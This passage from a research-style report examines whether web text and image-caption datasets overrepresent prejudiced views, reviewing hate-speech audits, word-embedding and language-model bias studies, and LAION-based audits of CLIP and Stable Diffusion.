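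Word lists also cannot distinguish a slur used as an insult from one that a victim quotes or a group has reclaimed. GPT-4o has some of the same difficulty. Mendu and colleagues attribute its lower accuracy on hate and violence to pages that report hateful statements without endorsing them. Some of the hateful text in corpora also appears in material that researchers collected to study hate speech. *Self-Train, Then Buy* (2026) reports that between 34% and 60% of the test texts in three hate-speech benchmarks occur in Dolma 1.7, either whole or as a run of 13 words. These benchmarks also contain harmless examples, so the overlap does not measure how much hateful text the corpus contains.

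Most detectors also miss polite prejudice, such as different advice for male and female data engineers, an example from the survey by Gallegos and colleagues. Gehman and colleagues acknowledge that their tool relies heavily on particular words and can miss subtle bias. The rate of hateful text is therefore a poor measure of how many pages express racist, sexist or ageist assumptions.

### The missing count of ageist text

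None of these audits reports a rate for ageist text, although ageist views are part of the original claim. Mendu and colleagues have no separate category for ageism. The main dataset behind the toxicity filter in *Apertus* labels violence and abuse, as well as bias about race and origin, gender and sexuality, religion, and ability, but not bias about age. Elazar and colleagues measured the sentiment of sentences about gender, race and religion, but not age.

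Audits cover racist and sexist text better than ageist text, but most combine the two with other kinds of abuse. The Apertus developers, for example, merged all five labels into a single yes-or-no judgement. Such combined figures cannot show whether racism is more overrepresented than sexism, or whether only one of them is overrepresented.

The available tools are also poorly suited to detecting ageism. English has fewer slurs for old people than for ethnic minorities, and ageist remarks often sound kind, as when a writer praises an 80-year-old for "still" being able to use a computer. Measuring ageist text would require people to label statements about age, including the friendly ones, and a classifier that can reproduce their labels. Until someone does that, the claim that ageist views are overrepresented rests on who writes online and on evidence about rudeness in general.

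### Overrepresented compared with what

Showing that web text overrepresents harmful views requires a baseline as well as an accurate count. Bender and colleagues compare web text with the general population, which suggests using surveys of attitudes as the baseline. But the percentage of people who hold a view can't be compared directly with the percentage of pages that express it. Officer and colleagues classified 24% of people as highly ageist. If 1% of web pages were ageist, that wouldn't show that the web underrepresents ageism, because most pages don't discuss old people.

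A fairer comparison would use only pages that deal with the subject, and the figures from Mendu and colleagues allow a rough one for hate and violence. In FineWeb, 0.3% of pages promote hate or violence and 3.5% discuss it neutrally or critically, so about 8% of the pages on the subject promote it. In unfiltered Common Crawl, the share is about 14%. No survey asks the public a matching question, so it is unclear whether either share is higher than it would be for people in general.

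Offline speech would be a closer match, but no record of everyday conversation exists on the scale of the web. Gehman and colleagues compared their results with an earlier estimate that 0.1% to 3% of online content is abusive, and suggested that the two corpora "merely reflect" natural rates of toxicity. But that estimate describes the internet too, so it can't be used to tell whether people are more hostile online than offline. The 4.3% figure for GPT-2's training data is also above the estimated range.

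Another possible standard is that a corpus should contain no hateful text. Luccioni and Viviano argue that even if Common Crawl accurately portrays how people talk, it is debatable whether developers should train models on it. A standard of zero is a reasonable basis for choosing data, but it doesn't compare the corpus with the population, so a corpus that matched public opinion exactly could still fail.

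### How a few people can make a view look common

Lee, Neumann and colleagues also asked Americans to guess what share of Reddit users had posted severely toxic comments. The average guess was 43%, while the measured share was 3.1%. Readers see what people post but can't easily count the users who post nothing hostile.

An invented example shows how heavy posting affects a corpus. Suppose 20 people in a town of 1,000 hold a hostile view of immigrants and each write 50 posts a month, while everyone else writes five. They are 2% of the town but write 17% of its posts. The hostile view is overrepresented if they express it in one post out of five, which is 3.4% of all posts, but underrepresented if they express it in one out of 20, which is 0.8%. Even at the lower rate, someone who reads 100 random posts has a 57% chance of seeing it at least once.

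Heavy posters can therefore make a view highly visible without making it overrepresented in the text. Whether they also make it overrepresented depends on how often they bring it up, which can't be determined from the share of toxic accounts. Another possible influence, according to Luccioni and Viviano, is that people behave worse online because they get no immediate reaction from others. Duplicate text in a corpus can add to the imbalance. Elazar and colleagues found that about half of the documents in RedPajama, another training corpus, were duplicates, so one author's page may count many times.

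The counts support a limited version of the claim about frequency. Web corpora contain openly hateful text, and the best current estimate is that it makes up less than 1% of pages. Even 0.2% of the 2.6 billion pages in Common Crawl's late-2020 release would be more than 5 million pages. But none of the audits compares how common racist, sexist or ageist views are in a corpus with how common they are in the population. Researchers could collect web passages about older workers, for example, and ask a representative sample of people to write about the same subject. Raters who did not know where each passage came from could then judge both sets for prejudice. This would extend to prejudice the comparison that Kim and colleagues made for rudeness in Facebook comments.

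## How text without hostility teaches stereotypes

Hateful pages probably make up less than 1% of web text, and hate speech rarely mentions who becomes a nurse or an engineer, yet models show stereotypes about this too. The main rival to the overrepresentation claim is that models can learn such stereotypes from text that isn't hostile. A language model learns which words appear together, and in news reports, novels and encyclopedia articles, "nurse" appears near "she" and "engineer" near "he" often enough for the model to learn the pattern.

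### Prejudices and facts in the same word counts

*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016; published in *Science* in 2017) gave an early and influential version of this account. It used word embeddings that a program called GloVe had computed from 840 billion words of Common Crawl, based on co-occurrence, or how often two words appear near each other. The paper ran WEAT on these embeddings with lists of names and words from psychologists' experiments on human bias.

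The embeddings reproduced harmless human preferences, such as preferring flowers to insects, along with harmful ones. Women's names were closer than men's to words about family, and men's names were closer to words about careers (a score of 1.81, where the limit is 2). White Americans' names were closer to pleasant words than African Americans' names were (1.41), and young people's names were closer to pleasant words than old people's names were (1.21). WEAT only compares the two groups, so even with this age score, old people's names could have been closer to pleasant words than to unpleasant ones.

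Caliskan and colleagues then tested whether the same embeddings also reflected facts. For 50 occupations, they computed how much closer each word was to female words than to male ones, and compared the result with the percentage of women in that job in 2015 US labour statistics. The correlation was 0.90. For first names that both sexes use, such as Kelly and Jamie, the correlation with 1990 census data was 0.84. The embeddings therefore contained fairly accurate information about the gender makeup of occupations as well as a prejudice about African American names.

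They concluded that "eliminating bias is eliminating information". A historian using old job advertisements to infer whether men or women did a job needs the association between occupation and sex, but an employer ranking applicants should not use it. They therefore doubted that developers should erase associations from the embeddings and preferred to correct how each application uses them.

A statistic that is accurate for a group can still produce an error about a person. Turkish has one pronoun for "he" and "she". Caliskan and colleagues found that Google Translate turned "O bir doktor. O bir hemşire." into "He is a doctor. She is a nurse.", adding the sex of each person when the Turkish didn't specify it. Over the 50 occupations, it used "he" for most and "she" for about a quarter, and the embeddings almost perfectly predicted which pronoun it used.

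Narayanan put the claim more strongly in a blog post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, *Language necessarily contains human biases*, where he argues that a machine trained on language will inevitably absorb them. The draft paper also had "necessarily" in its title, but the published version dropped it. The weaker title fits the evidence better, because a few collections of English text can't show what all language must contain. Common Crawl also includes hateful pages, so the results from it don't settle whether ordinary text alone would have been enough to produce the same biases.

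### The same patterns in newspapers, encyclopedias and books

Text with little open abuse provides a better test. Caliskan and colleagues repeated all their tests on embeddings that a different program, word2vec, had produced from Google News, and again found large, statistically significant effects. The gender associations of occupations in the two sets of embeddings correlated at 0.88. *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors* (2019) reports similar patterns of gender bias in embeddings from Wikipedia, Common Crawl, Twitter and Google News. If open sexism were the main source, the bias should be clearly stronger in the Twitter embeddings than in the Wikipedia ones.

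Brunet and colleagues measured the association of science with men and the arts with women in 20 years of *New York Times* articles. The WEAT score was 1.14, with a standard deviation of 0.12 between training runs. Caliskan's team had obtained 1.24 from Common Crawl, using the same science and arts words and a slightly different list of gender words. The association was therefore about as strong in a professionally edited newspaper as on the open web. The articles that raised the score most included pieces with no hostility to women, such as obituaries of male astronomers and a list of new members of an academy of sciences, nearly all of them men.

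Racial associations could arise similarly. One list of unpleasant words in these tests contains "jail", "poverty" and "sickness". A group that journalists often mention in reports on prisons or poor housing would score as unpleasant on that list, even if every report were sympathetic.

The associations also change as society does. *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2017) compares embeddings from American texts from successive decades with the census. In every decade, an occupation's gender association correlated with the share of women who worked in it, and its association with Asian Americans also followed their share of its workers. We would expect this if writers were mostly describing who did which job. Charlesworth, Caliskan and Banaji (2022), in *Historical representations of social groups across 200 years of word embeddings*, extended this kind of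 analysis to 14 groups, including old and young people, in 850 billion words of English-language books from 1800 to 1999. But old books are weaker evidence about harmless text than modern newspapers are, because respectable publishers once printed open racism.

Text does not always match the world this closely. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) compares embeddings for 62 occupations with British employment figures and finds a correlation of 0.57. The embeddings therefore account for about 32% of the variation between occupations (the correlation squared), compared with 81% in Caliskan's American data. The two studies used different occupations and countries, so differences in the text may not explain the whole gap. Embeddings also only partly match people's beliefs. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), ten crowd workers judged whether each occupation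 word reflected a gender stereotype, and their judgements had a correlation of 0.51 with the embeddings.

### What writers mention and what they leave out

One reason for the mismatch is reporting bias, the tendency to write about what is unusual and leave out what everyone knows, such as that grass is green. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, questioned the assumption that people write about events as often as the events happen. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) repeats one of their examples, that journalists write far more about plane crashes than motorcycle crashes, though motorcycle crashes may be more common. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) connects reporting bias to the philosopher Paul Grice's rule of conversation that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more.

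Reporting bias can create a stereotype out of accurate sentences. Suppose that drivers in their forties and drivers in their eighties each cause 100 crashes in a region. Local reporters mention the driver's age in 60 of the stories about the older drivers, because they think readers will find it relevant, but in only 10 of the stories about the younger ones. The stories would then connect crashes with old age six times as often as with middle age, even though both groups caused the same number and every story could be true and polite. The same mechanism could explain the link between mental illness and violence that Bender and colleagues describe, since reporters rarely write about patients when nothing unusual happens.

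The habit of leaving out what readers would assume can also work against a stereotype. Writers seldom specify that a nurse is a woman but may well mention that one is a man. "Male nurse" could therefore be a more common phrase than "female nurse", even if most pronouns in the same articles are "she". Whether the text makes nursing look male or female depends on which words a researcher counts.

People who learn about something mainly from language can pick up similar distortions. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) cites research in which blind people's beliefs about animals' colours matched the inadequate information in what sighted people say about those colours. The paper also explains that models recognise impossible events more easily than unlikely ones because impossible events hardly appear in text, while writers discuss unlikely ones at length.

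Larger models may depend less on raw frequencies. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked models for the typical colours of objects. Earlier studies had found that small models such as GPT-2 exaggerate reporting bias, but the results for GPT-3 and Google's PaLM suggested that very large models can overcome some forms of it. This limits any explanation that relies only on which words appear close together. The finding may not carry over to stereotypes. A model can work out a banana's typical colour from other text, such as a botanical description, but no reference work corrects the impression that old people are bad drivers.

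### Measuring an association between words

Researchers often measure how strongly two words go together with pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of how much more often they appear together than they would by chance:

$$\text{PMI}(x,y) = \log_2 \frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}$$

Here $P(x)$ is the share of sentences that contain the word $x$, and $P(x,y)$ is the share that contain both $x$ and $y$. A PMI of 0 means the words appear together as often as they would by chance. Each additional unit, called a bit, doubles the ratio.

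In an invented corpus of 10,000 sentences, "old" occurs in 100, "forgetful" in 50, and both in 5. By chance, the two words would share 100 × 50 / 10,000 = 0.5 sentences. They share ten times as many, so their PMI is log₂(10), or about 3.3 bits. "Young" occurs in 200 sentences, one of which also contains "forgetful". That is exactly the number expected by chance, so the PMI is 0. A model trained on this corpus would tend to give "forgetful" a higher probability than chance after "old" but not after "young".

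Now suppose some of the five sentences are insults and a developer deletes them. This also slightly lowers the counts for each word.

| Corpus | Sentences | With "old" | With "forgetful" | With both | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10,000 | 100 | 50 | 5 | 3.3 |
| One hostile sentence deleted | 9,999 | 99 | 49 | 4 | 3.0 |
| Four hostile sentences deleted | 9,996 | 96 | 46 | 1 | 1.2 |

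If one of the five was hostile, the stereotype survives almost intact. If four were, most of it disappears, although hostile text made up only 0.04% of the corpus. The share of the association that comes from hostile text matters, not the share of the corpus. As an approximation, if hostile text supplies a fraction $h$ of the sentences that contain both words, deleting it lowers the PMI by

$$\log_2 \frac{1}{1-h}$$

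Removing hostile text would lower the association between two words by one bit only if hostile text supplied half of the sentences containing both. This is plausible for a slur and the group it targets, because almost everyone who puts them in the same sentence is insulting someone or quoting an insult, but it is much less plausible for "nurse" and "she".

PMI is unreliable for rare words. If a word occurred only once in the corpus, in a sentence that happened to contain "old", its PMI with "old" would be log₂(100), or 6.6 bits, twice the figure for "forgetful". Any study that uses PMI has to keep such coincidences from dominating the results.

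PMI predicts the bias of embeddings fairly well. Brunet and colleagues computed WEAT scores for 2,000 random sets of words, once from the GloVe embeddings and once directly from a table of PMI values, with negative values set to zero. The PMI scores explained about 73% of the variation in the embedding scores. Some of the influence was indirect, since several of the articles with the largest effect on the bias between science and the arts contained none of the test's science or arts words, only related ones.

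### When language models acquire stereotypes

In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for the same connection in full language models. They tested over 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training. Most came from OLMo 2, Pythia and DataDecide, three model families whose developers also released the training data. The two main tests were a revised CrowS-Pairs with 1,677 sentence pairs and a part of StereoSet with 2,106 items. The scores measure how often a model favours the stereotype, after adjusting for sentence length.

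The bias appeared early. The smallest OLMo 2 model, with 1 billion parameters, scored 46.1% on CrowS-Pairs before any training. An untrained network's preferences are arbitrary, so the starting score need not be exactly 50%. The model scored 54.9% after 10,000 training steps, 58.1% after 130,000, and 59.7% at the end of pretraining, nearly 1.8 million steps later. Almost nine-tenths of the rise came in the first 130,000 steps, about 7% of pretraining.

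The model was learning to predict ordinary text over the same period. Across checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter model, the bias score correlated with how well the model predicted the last word of a story passage. The correlation was between 0.89 and 0.96 for CrowS-Pairs and between 0.80 and 0.91 for StereoSet, depending on which checkpoints Yahia and colleagues included. They suggest that stereotypes are frequent word patterns like any others, so a model picks them up as it learns the language. The timing fits this explanation, but the correlations are weak evidence for it, because any two quantities that rise quickly and then level off will correlate strongly, whatever their causes.

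A more direct test compared the models with their own training text. Yahia and colleagues counted words in a large sample of each model's pretraining data, treating two words as occurring together if they were within 40 words of each other. For an item about whether Italians are lazy or diligent, they subtracted the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of "Italy" and "diligent" from that of "Italy" and "lazy". They then checked whether the model preferred the stereotype more strongly on items where this difference was larger. They added 1 to every count to handle rare words, and adjusted the correlation for word frequency and the difference in length between the two sentences.

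The correlation was absent before training. It rose sharply early in pretraining and then changed little, and from step 2,000 onward it was positive and statistically significant for both tests and both models, OLMo 2 and Pythia. In the finished pretrained models, it was clearly above zero for most types of bias. Yahia and colleagues plot its size over time but give no figure in the text. With 1,677 pairs, even a correlation of 0.05, which would account for only 0.25% of the variation, would be statistically significant. The study therefore shows that word patterns in the corpus are correlated with preferences in the model, but not that the patterns explain most of the preferences.

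### The same text with different random starts

Models trained on identical text can still differ somewhat in their biases. Yahia and colleagues compared ten Pythia models, each with 410 million parameters and the same design and training data. The models differed only in their random seed, which determines the network's starting values and the order in which it sees the text. Scores ranged from 48.8% to 52.8% on CrowS-Pairs and from 56.6% to 59.5% on StereoSet. The least biased model on one test was not the least biased on the other, so a developer could not train several models and pick one as the fairest on both.

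Scores for single traits varied more. The gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring seeds was 19 percentage points for physical appearance and 11 for age. These categories have only 72 and 91 pairs, so the gaps amount to 14 and 10 pairs. Word counts can't explain any of these differences, because all ten models trained on the same text. For age, the evidence is too weak to support any explanation. The finished OLMo 2 model with 1 billion parameters preferred the ageist sentence in 57.1% of pairs, and the margin of error includes 50%.

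### Different text with similar results

If models learn stereotypes from ordinary text, replacing one large corpus with another should change those stereotypes little. Yahia and colleagues tested 25 DataDecide models that differed only in their data recipe. Each had about 1 billion parameters and was trained on about 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The margin of error is about 2.4 percentage points for each CrowS-Pairs score and 2.1 for each StereoSet score.

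| Training text | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | 58.2% | 60.7% |
| FineWeb-Edu, web pages that a classifier rated as educational | 57.2% | 61.4% |
| Dolma 1.7 | 56.2% | 61.0% |
| Dolma 1.7 without Reddit | 56.3% | 60.4% |
| DCLM-Baseline, filtered web pages | 59.2% | 61.9% |
| The 3% of DCLM-Baseline that a classifier rated most educational | 52.0% | 60.0% |

Most recipes gave similar overall scores. The model trained on educational pages was about as biased as the one trained on C4, which is hard to explain if hostile text is the main source of bias. Some of the variation between recipes was due to chance. The standard deviation on CrowS-Pairs was 1.8 points across the 25 recipes and 1.2 across the ten random seeds. If chance affects the larger models as much as the smaller ones, it accounts for nearly half of the variance between recipes.

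Critics of web data mention Reddit more often than any other site, but removing it from Dolma hardly changed the overall scores. The gender scores moved closer to 50% on both tests. The race scores moved in opposite directions on the two tests, so the experiment doesn't show whether Reddit makes a model more racist. It also tested only posts from Reddit itself, not the pages Reddit users had linked to, which GPT-2 was trained on. Other changes had equally uneven effects. Keeping only the tenth of documents that a quality classifier ranked highest raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.9 for another.

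The strictest educational filter is an exception. It lowered the CrowS-Pairs score by about 7 points, more than chance is likely to produce, although the fall on StereoSet was within the margin of error. This suggests that the choice of text can matter, but a filter that discards 97% of a corpus removes jokes, gossip, fiction and most news along with any abuse, so the result is consistent with either explanation.

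### Small changes after pretraining

Yahia and colleagues also measured stereotypes after post-training. The OLMo 2 model with 1 billion parameters had the same overall CrowS-Pairs score, 59.7%, at the end of pretraining and as a finished assistant. Its race score fell from 59.5% to 56.3%, while its nationality score rose from 53.2% to 57.9%.

They also measured the strength of the preference as the average gap in log-probability between the stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences. In OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, post-training changed the gap by −1.8% to −4.0% for race, −0.4% to +8.1% for gender, and −8.9% to +14.1% for professions. Only three of the nine changes were statistically clear, and all three were increases.

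Yahia and colleagues tested whether post-training had changed how the models produce these preferences. They added random noise to a model's internal values for the word that names the group, which weakened the preference for the stereotype. They then restored the original values in one place at a time and measured how much of the preference returned. In the finished assistant, values from the pretrained model restored almost as much of the preference as the assistant's own values did, and the reverse was also true. This result is less surprising given that post-training had barely changed the parameters of these small models. The tests also use sentence probabilities, so they don't show how an assistant answers a question.

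### How much of the association is hostile

The ordinary-text account predicts the correlation between corpus and model, but the correlation doesn't prove that the word pairs cause the bias. A model may learn the "lazy Italians" stereotype from many related words, as the indirect effects in the newspaper articles Brunet studied suggest.

The tests also contribute to the correlation. Crowd workers wrote the items from stereotypes they knew, and people who write web pages know the same stereotypes. The items also vary in quality, as the validity checks by Nangia and colleagues showed. An item that expresses no real stereotype will probably show little preference in the corpus or in the model, while a familiar stereotype will show one in both. A mixture of good and bad items could therefore create a positive correlation without showing where the model learned the familiar stereotypes. The two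 tests also sometimes give conflicting results about whether a bias exists. On average, the 25 DataDecide models preferred the stereotyped sentence in 44% of CrowS-Pairs items about religion and 64% of StereoSet items about religion.

The most important gap is that Yahia and colleagues counted hostile and ordinary passages together. An insult that puts "old" near "forgetful" raises the PMI exactly as much as a medical article that does the same, so their results fit both explanations for any particular stereotype.

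In Elazar and colleagues' count of OpenWebText, about 1% of the mentions of minority groups were possibly offensive. If a trait were equally common in harmless and offensive mentions, hostile text would supply about 1% of the association between the group and the trait. But suppose a degrading trait appears in one in 1,000 harmless mentions and one in five offensive ones. Then 100,000 mentions would include 99 harmless passages with the trait and 200 offensive ones, and hostile text would supply about two-thirds of the association.

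The main source probably differs from one stereotype to another. Ordinary text is the more likely source of the association between sex and jobs such as nursing and engineering, because the embeddings follow employment statistics and the same pattern appears in newspapers. Hostile text could be the main source of beliefs that few people express politely, such as that an ethnic group is dirty. Researchers could test this by labelling the passages behind each association as hostile or not, then computing the PMI with and without the hostile ones. If the ordinary passages alone predicted the model's preferences as well as the full set did, the case against hostile text as the main cause would be much stronger.

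## Image data: hateful captions, skewed portrayals and labels

Some image models have training data that anyone can inspect, so researchers can look for hostile content and ordinary associations in the data and compare them with the finished models. LAION, a German non-profit, publishes lists of web images and their captions, drawn from Common Crawl. LAION-400M contains about 400 million image-caption pairs, and LAION-5B contains more than 5 billion. The 2.3 billion pairs in LAION-5B with English captions form a subset called LAION-2B-en. Developers have trained the image generator Stable Diffusion and open copies of CLIP on these collections. The captions are alt-text, which web page authors attach to pictures for readers who can't see them.

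### Hate in the captions

In *Into the LAION's Den*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) sampled 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from LAION-2B-en. They used pysentimiento, a classifier trained to detect racism and misogyny, to score each caption from 0 to 1 for hate, for aggression and for singling out particular people. Their Hate Content Rate is the percentage of captions that score above a chosen threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, it was 0.298% for LAION-400M and 0.344% for LAION-2B-en.

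Birhane and colleagues describe this as an increase of nearly 12%, which is cautious because it compares the low end of the margin of error for the larger dataset (0.341%) with the high end for the smaller one (0.304%). The central estimates differ by 15%. The larger dataset has about one more hateful caption in every 2,200 than the smaller one, and some 8 million in total.

The difference is too large to be sampling error, but it could come from the classifier, which also reacts to sexual language. The classifier scored captions as hateful for about 6% of the pictures that LAION's own filter rated as unsafe to view at work, and for 0.24% of the others. If those two rates held in both datasets, an increase of less than one percentage point in the share of unsafe pictures would account for the whole rise, even if racism had not increased. Some of the captions it flagged are also harmless.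 *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023), an earlier audit of the same datasets, lists a caption for a T-shirt with a cheeky slogan that scored above 0.5 for singling people out.

### "Criminal" as a label for faces

To find out whether the models had also changed, Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, tested 14 open CLIP-type models, each trained on one of the two datasets. They used photographs of 597 people who identified themselves as Black, white, Latin or Asian, all with a neutral expression and the same grey T-shirt. For each photograph, the model chose the best match from eight phrases: "A photo of a human being", or the same phrase with "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "orangutan", "thief", "criminal" or "suspicious person". The seven offensive labels came from a test OpenAI had run on the original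 CLIP.

The table shows how often models of three designs classified men as "criminal", with separate versions trained on LAION-400M and LAION-2B-en. ViT-L-14 has 428 million parameters, and the other two designs have about 150 million each.

| Group | ViT-L-14 (large) | ViT-B-16 (small) | ViT-B-32 (small) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 12% → 77% | 89% → 49% | 99% → 80% |
| Latino men | 2% → 71% | 84% → 38% | 98% → 51% |
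| White men | 8% → 61% | 63% → 27% | 89% → 33% |
| Asian men | 0% → 29% | 42% → 10% | 89% → 10% |

In the large model, the "criminal" label became more common by 65 percentage points for Black men, 69 for Latino men and 53 for white men. For all three groups, "suspicious person" fell by about as much as "criminal" rose, and "human being" changed by no more than six points, so the model had mostly swapped one insulting label for another. The "human being" label fell most for white women, by 56 points, which is hard to attribute to racist captions.

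With the larger dataset, the two small models labeled men of every group "criminal" less often. But social bias is a difference between groups, and the gap between Black and white men did not follow the overall rate. It grew from 4 to 16 points in the large model and from 10 to 46 points in ViT-B-32, and shrank from 26 to 23 points in ViT-B-16. With the smaller dataset, ViT-B-32 labeled almost every man a criminal, which left little room for a larger gap.

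Birhane and colleagues also report that training on more data made the models less likely to label people as animals or apes. The change was tiny because the probability was close to zero with both datasets. *DataComp* (2023) likewise reports that models trained on another web collection had at most a 0.1% probability of classifying a human face as non-human.

These results are fragile. The increase in the large model comes from a single training run on the larger dataset, and models trained on identical text can differ noticeably because of their random starting values. Birhane and colleagues say that different labels, differently worded phrases or another model design could reverse the result. Their 2023 audit had found that, with the model's size and design held constant, the association with "criminal" doubled for Black women and quintupled for Black men. The 2024 audit shows that the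 direction of the change depends on which model the auditors choose.

### Why the two datasets cannot isolate hate

Even a solid increase would not show that hateful captions caused it, because LAION-2B-en differs from LAION-400M in many other ways. It is more than five times as large, and nearly 30% of its pairs are duplicates. LAION keeps a pair only if a CLIP model gives the image and caption a high enough similarity score, and it lowered the minimum from 0.30 to 0.28 for the larger dataset, which let in captions that fit their pictures less well. Birhane and colleagues suspect that the larger dataset also draws on worse parts of Common Crawl. The models' training differed too, and the researchers think the number of passes through the data and the number of examples used for each update probably affected the results.

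If the extra hateful captions were the cause, they should have shifted the small models in the same direction, unless only a large model can learn from such rare examples. A clean test would be to train the same model twice on LAION-2B-en, once with the hateful captions and once with harmless image-caption pairs in their place.

The increase could also come from police mugshots in the training data. An unsmiling person who faces the camera in plain clothing looks a lot like someone in a mugshot. Websites that publish mugshots may caption them with the word "criminal" or the name of an offence, and a larger dataset probably includes more of these pictures. This would explain why the models apply the label so often to white men as well. It could also explain part of the racial gap if police arrest Black and Latino men more often and websites publish their mugshots more often.

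### Who appears in pictures with crime words

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, measured how often captions connect crime with different groups. A detection program drew about 277 million boxes around people in the dataset's pictures. Discarding the smallest boxes left about 200 million, in 108 million pictures. Three AI models then labelled samples of the boxes by apparent gender and by apparent race or ethnicity. Girrbach and colleagues trained two classifiers almost exclusively on examples where all three models agreed, then used the classifiers to label the rest.

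About 42% of the boxes showed men and 35% showed women. About 28% showed White people, roughly four times as many as showed Black people, the next largest group, but the classifier marked race as unclear in more than half of the boxes. The labels describe how people look to others, which is partly a matter of opinion. In a check of 648 images, two human annotators agreed on race only slightly more often with each other than with the classifier.

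The researchers then selected the pictures whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words and compared each group's share of these pictures with its share of the whole dataset.

| Group | Change in share when the caption has a crime word |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
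| East Asian | −22% |

A 206% increase means Middle Eastern people are about three times as common in these pictures as in the whole dataset. This figure may be somewhat inflated. Girrbach and colleagues found training pictures for the race classifier by searching captions for words connected with each group's countries. If many of the Middle Eastern examples were news photographs of armed conflict, the classifier may have learned to treat uniforms or weapons as signs that a person is Middle Eastern.

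A crime word in a caption also doesn't mean that the person pictured is a suspect, since they could be a victim, a police officer or a judge. Even so, a model trained on pairs of pictures and captions will connect the word with the faces it appears beside. In LAION-400M, Middle Eastern people have by far the strongest association with crime words, but Birhane's 2024 audit did not test them as a separate group. Among the groups that correspond to the audit's four, Black people have the strongest association, followed by Latino people, and white and East Asian people tie for the weakest. The audit's two small models trained on this dataset applied "criminal" to Black, Latino, white and Asian men in nearly the same order. The large model did not, and with only four groups the match could easily be a coincidence.

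Like Yahia's word counts, these figures combine hostile and ordinary captions. Hateful captions make up only about 0.3% of the dataset, but crime captions are also a small part of it, so a noticeable share of crime captions could be hateful.

### How well the data predict gender bias

Girrbach and colleagues had enough data on gender to compare the dataset with models. They took 2,261 social roles, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner", and 356 other words that people use about each other. For each word, they took the pictures that had it in the caption and showed only men or only women, and measured the data's bias as the share that showed women.

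They measured bias in CLIP by calculating how much closer each word was to pictures of women than to pictures of men, using a formula similar to WEAT. For Stable Diffusion, they requested pictures for each word, kept up to 100 that showed one person recognisable as a man or a woman, and counted the women.

A straight line predicted the models' bias from the data's bias fairly well. For CLIP, the correlation was between 0.75 and 0.84, depending on which pictures of men and women they used for the test. For two versions of Stable Diffusion, it was 0.80. The corresponding values of R² were 0.57 to 0.71 for CLIP and about 0.64 for Stable Diffusion. The paper summarises this as a prediction of 60% to 70% of gender bias, but R² measures something narrower:

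$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_c (y_c - \hat{y}_c)^2}{\sum_c (y_c - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here $y_c$ is the model's bias for word $c$, $\hat{y}_c$ is the value that the line predicts from the data, and $\bar{y}$ is the model's average bias over all words. R² is 1 if the line predicts the bias for every word perfectly and 0 if it does no better than guessing the average each time. A value of 0.64 means that the line accounts for 64% of the variation between words, not that the data caused 64% of the bias.

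A high R² is also compatible with strong bias amplification, because R² doesn't measure whether the model exaggerates the differences between roles. Suppose women appear in 40% of the pictures captioned with one role, 50% with a second and 60% with a third, and a model draws women 20%, 50% and 80% of the time. A straight line fits these numbers exactly, so R² is 1, even though the model has tripled the gap between the first role and the third. R² would also be 1 if the model drew women ten percentage points less often for every role.

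The correlation does not prove that the counted pictures caused the bias either. Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of LAION-5B, but Girrbach and colleagues predicted its bias from counts in LAION-400M. The prediction worked because both datasets come from the web and probably contain similar patterns. Anything else that follows the same patterns would predict the model's bias too.

The unexplained 30% to 40% has several possible sources. Some of it is probably measurement error, since the classifiers mislabel some people and 100 generated pictures give only an estimate. Some words have more than one meaning, so a caption with "pitcher" may describe a jug. A word can also become associated with a gender indirectly, for example by appearing with another word that often accompanies pictures of men. Finally, the training process may change the associations. Fitting curves instead of straight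 lines raised R² by only one to three percentage points, so a more flexible formula based on the same counts would not explain much more.

Despite these limits, the study is good evidence that ordinary associations matter. The gender balance in pictures of sailors or homeowners comes almost entirely from captions with no hostility, because hateful captions are far too rare to determine it. That balance predicts the models' behaviour across thousands of words.

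The same analysis was inconclusive for race. Too few captions combined a given role with a picture of someone who wasn't white, so the researchers could not estimate the data's bias reliably. Harmful content is a more plausible explanation for racial bias than for other kinds of bias, but neither the LAION audits by Birhane's team nor the counts by Girrbach's team show how much racial bias comes from hateful captions and how much from ordinary ones.

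### Pictures show what text can leave out

Image data can be more skewed than text from similar sources. Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*, searched Google Images for 3,495 social categories and collected the first 100 results for each. Paid annotators recorded the gender of the faces. The researchers then compared the results with how male or female each category was in Google News text, as measured by word embeddings.

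Largely the same categories were associated with men or with women in both sources (r = 0.5), but the associations were more extreme in the pictures. More categories also leaned male in the pictures (62%) than in the text (56%). One reason is that a writer can leave gender out. "The doctor administered the test" doesn't specify the doctor's gender, but a photograph of a doctor nearly always suggests one.

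The comparison between pictures and text depends partly on how the researchers scaled the two measures. The picture score is the balance of men and women, while the text score comes from embeddings rescaled so that the most female category gets −1 and the most male gets +1. Comparing the pictures with employment figures avoids this problem. Across 685 occupations, men made up an average of 54% of workers in US statistics for 2019 and about 58% of the people in Google's pictures, so the pictures exaggerated the male majority slightly on average.

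A model that learned the true shares of men and women in each job would have what Suresh and Guttag call historical bias. Pictures that overrepresent men add representation bias, because someone has chosen which workers to photograph, publish or rank highly.

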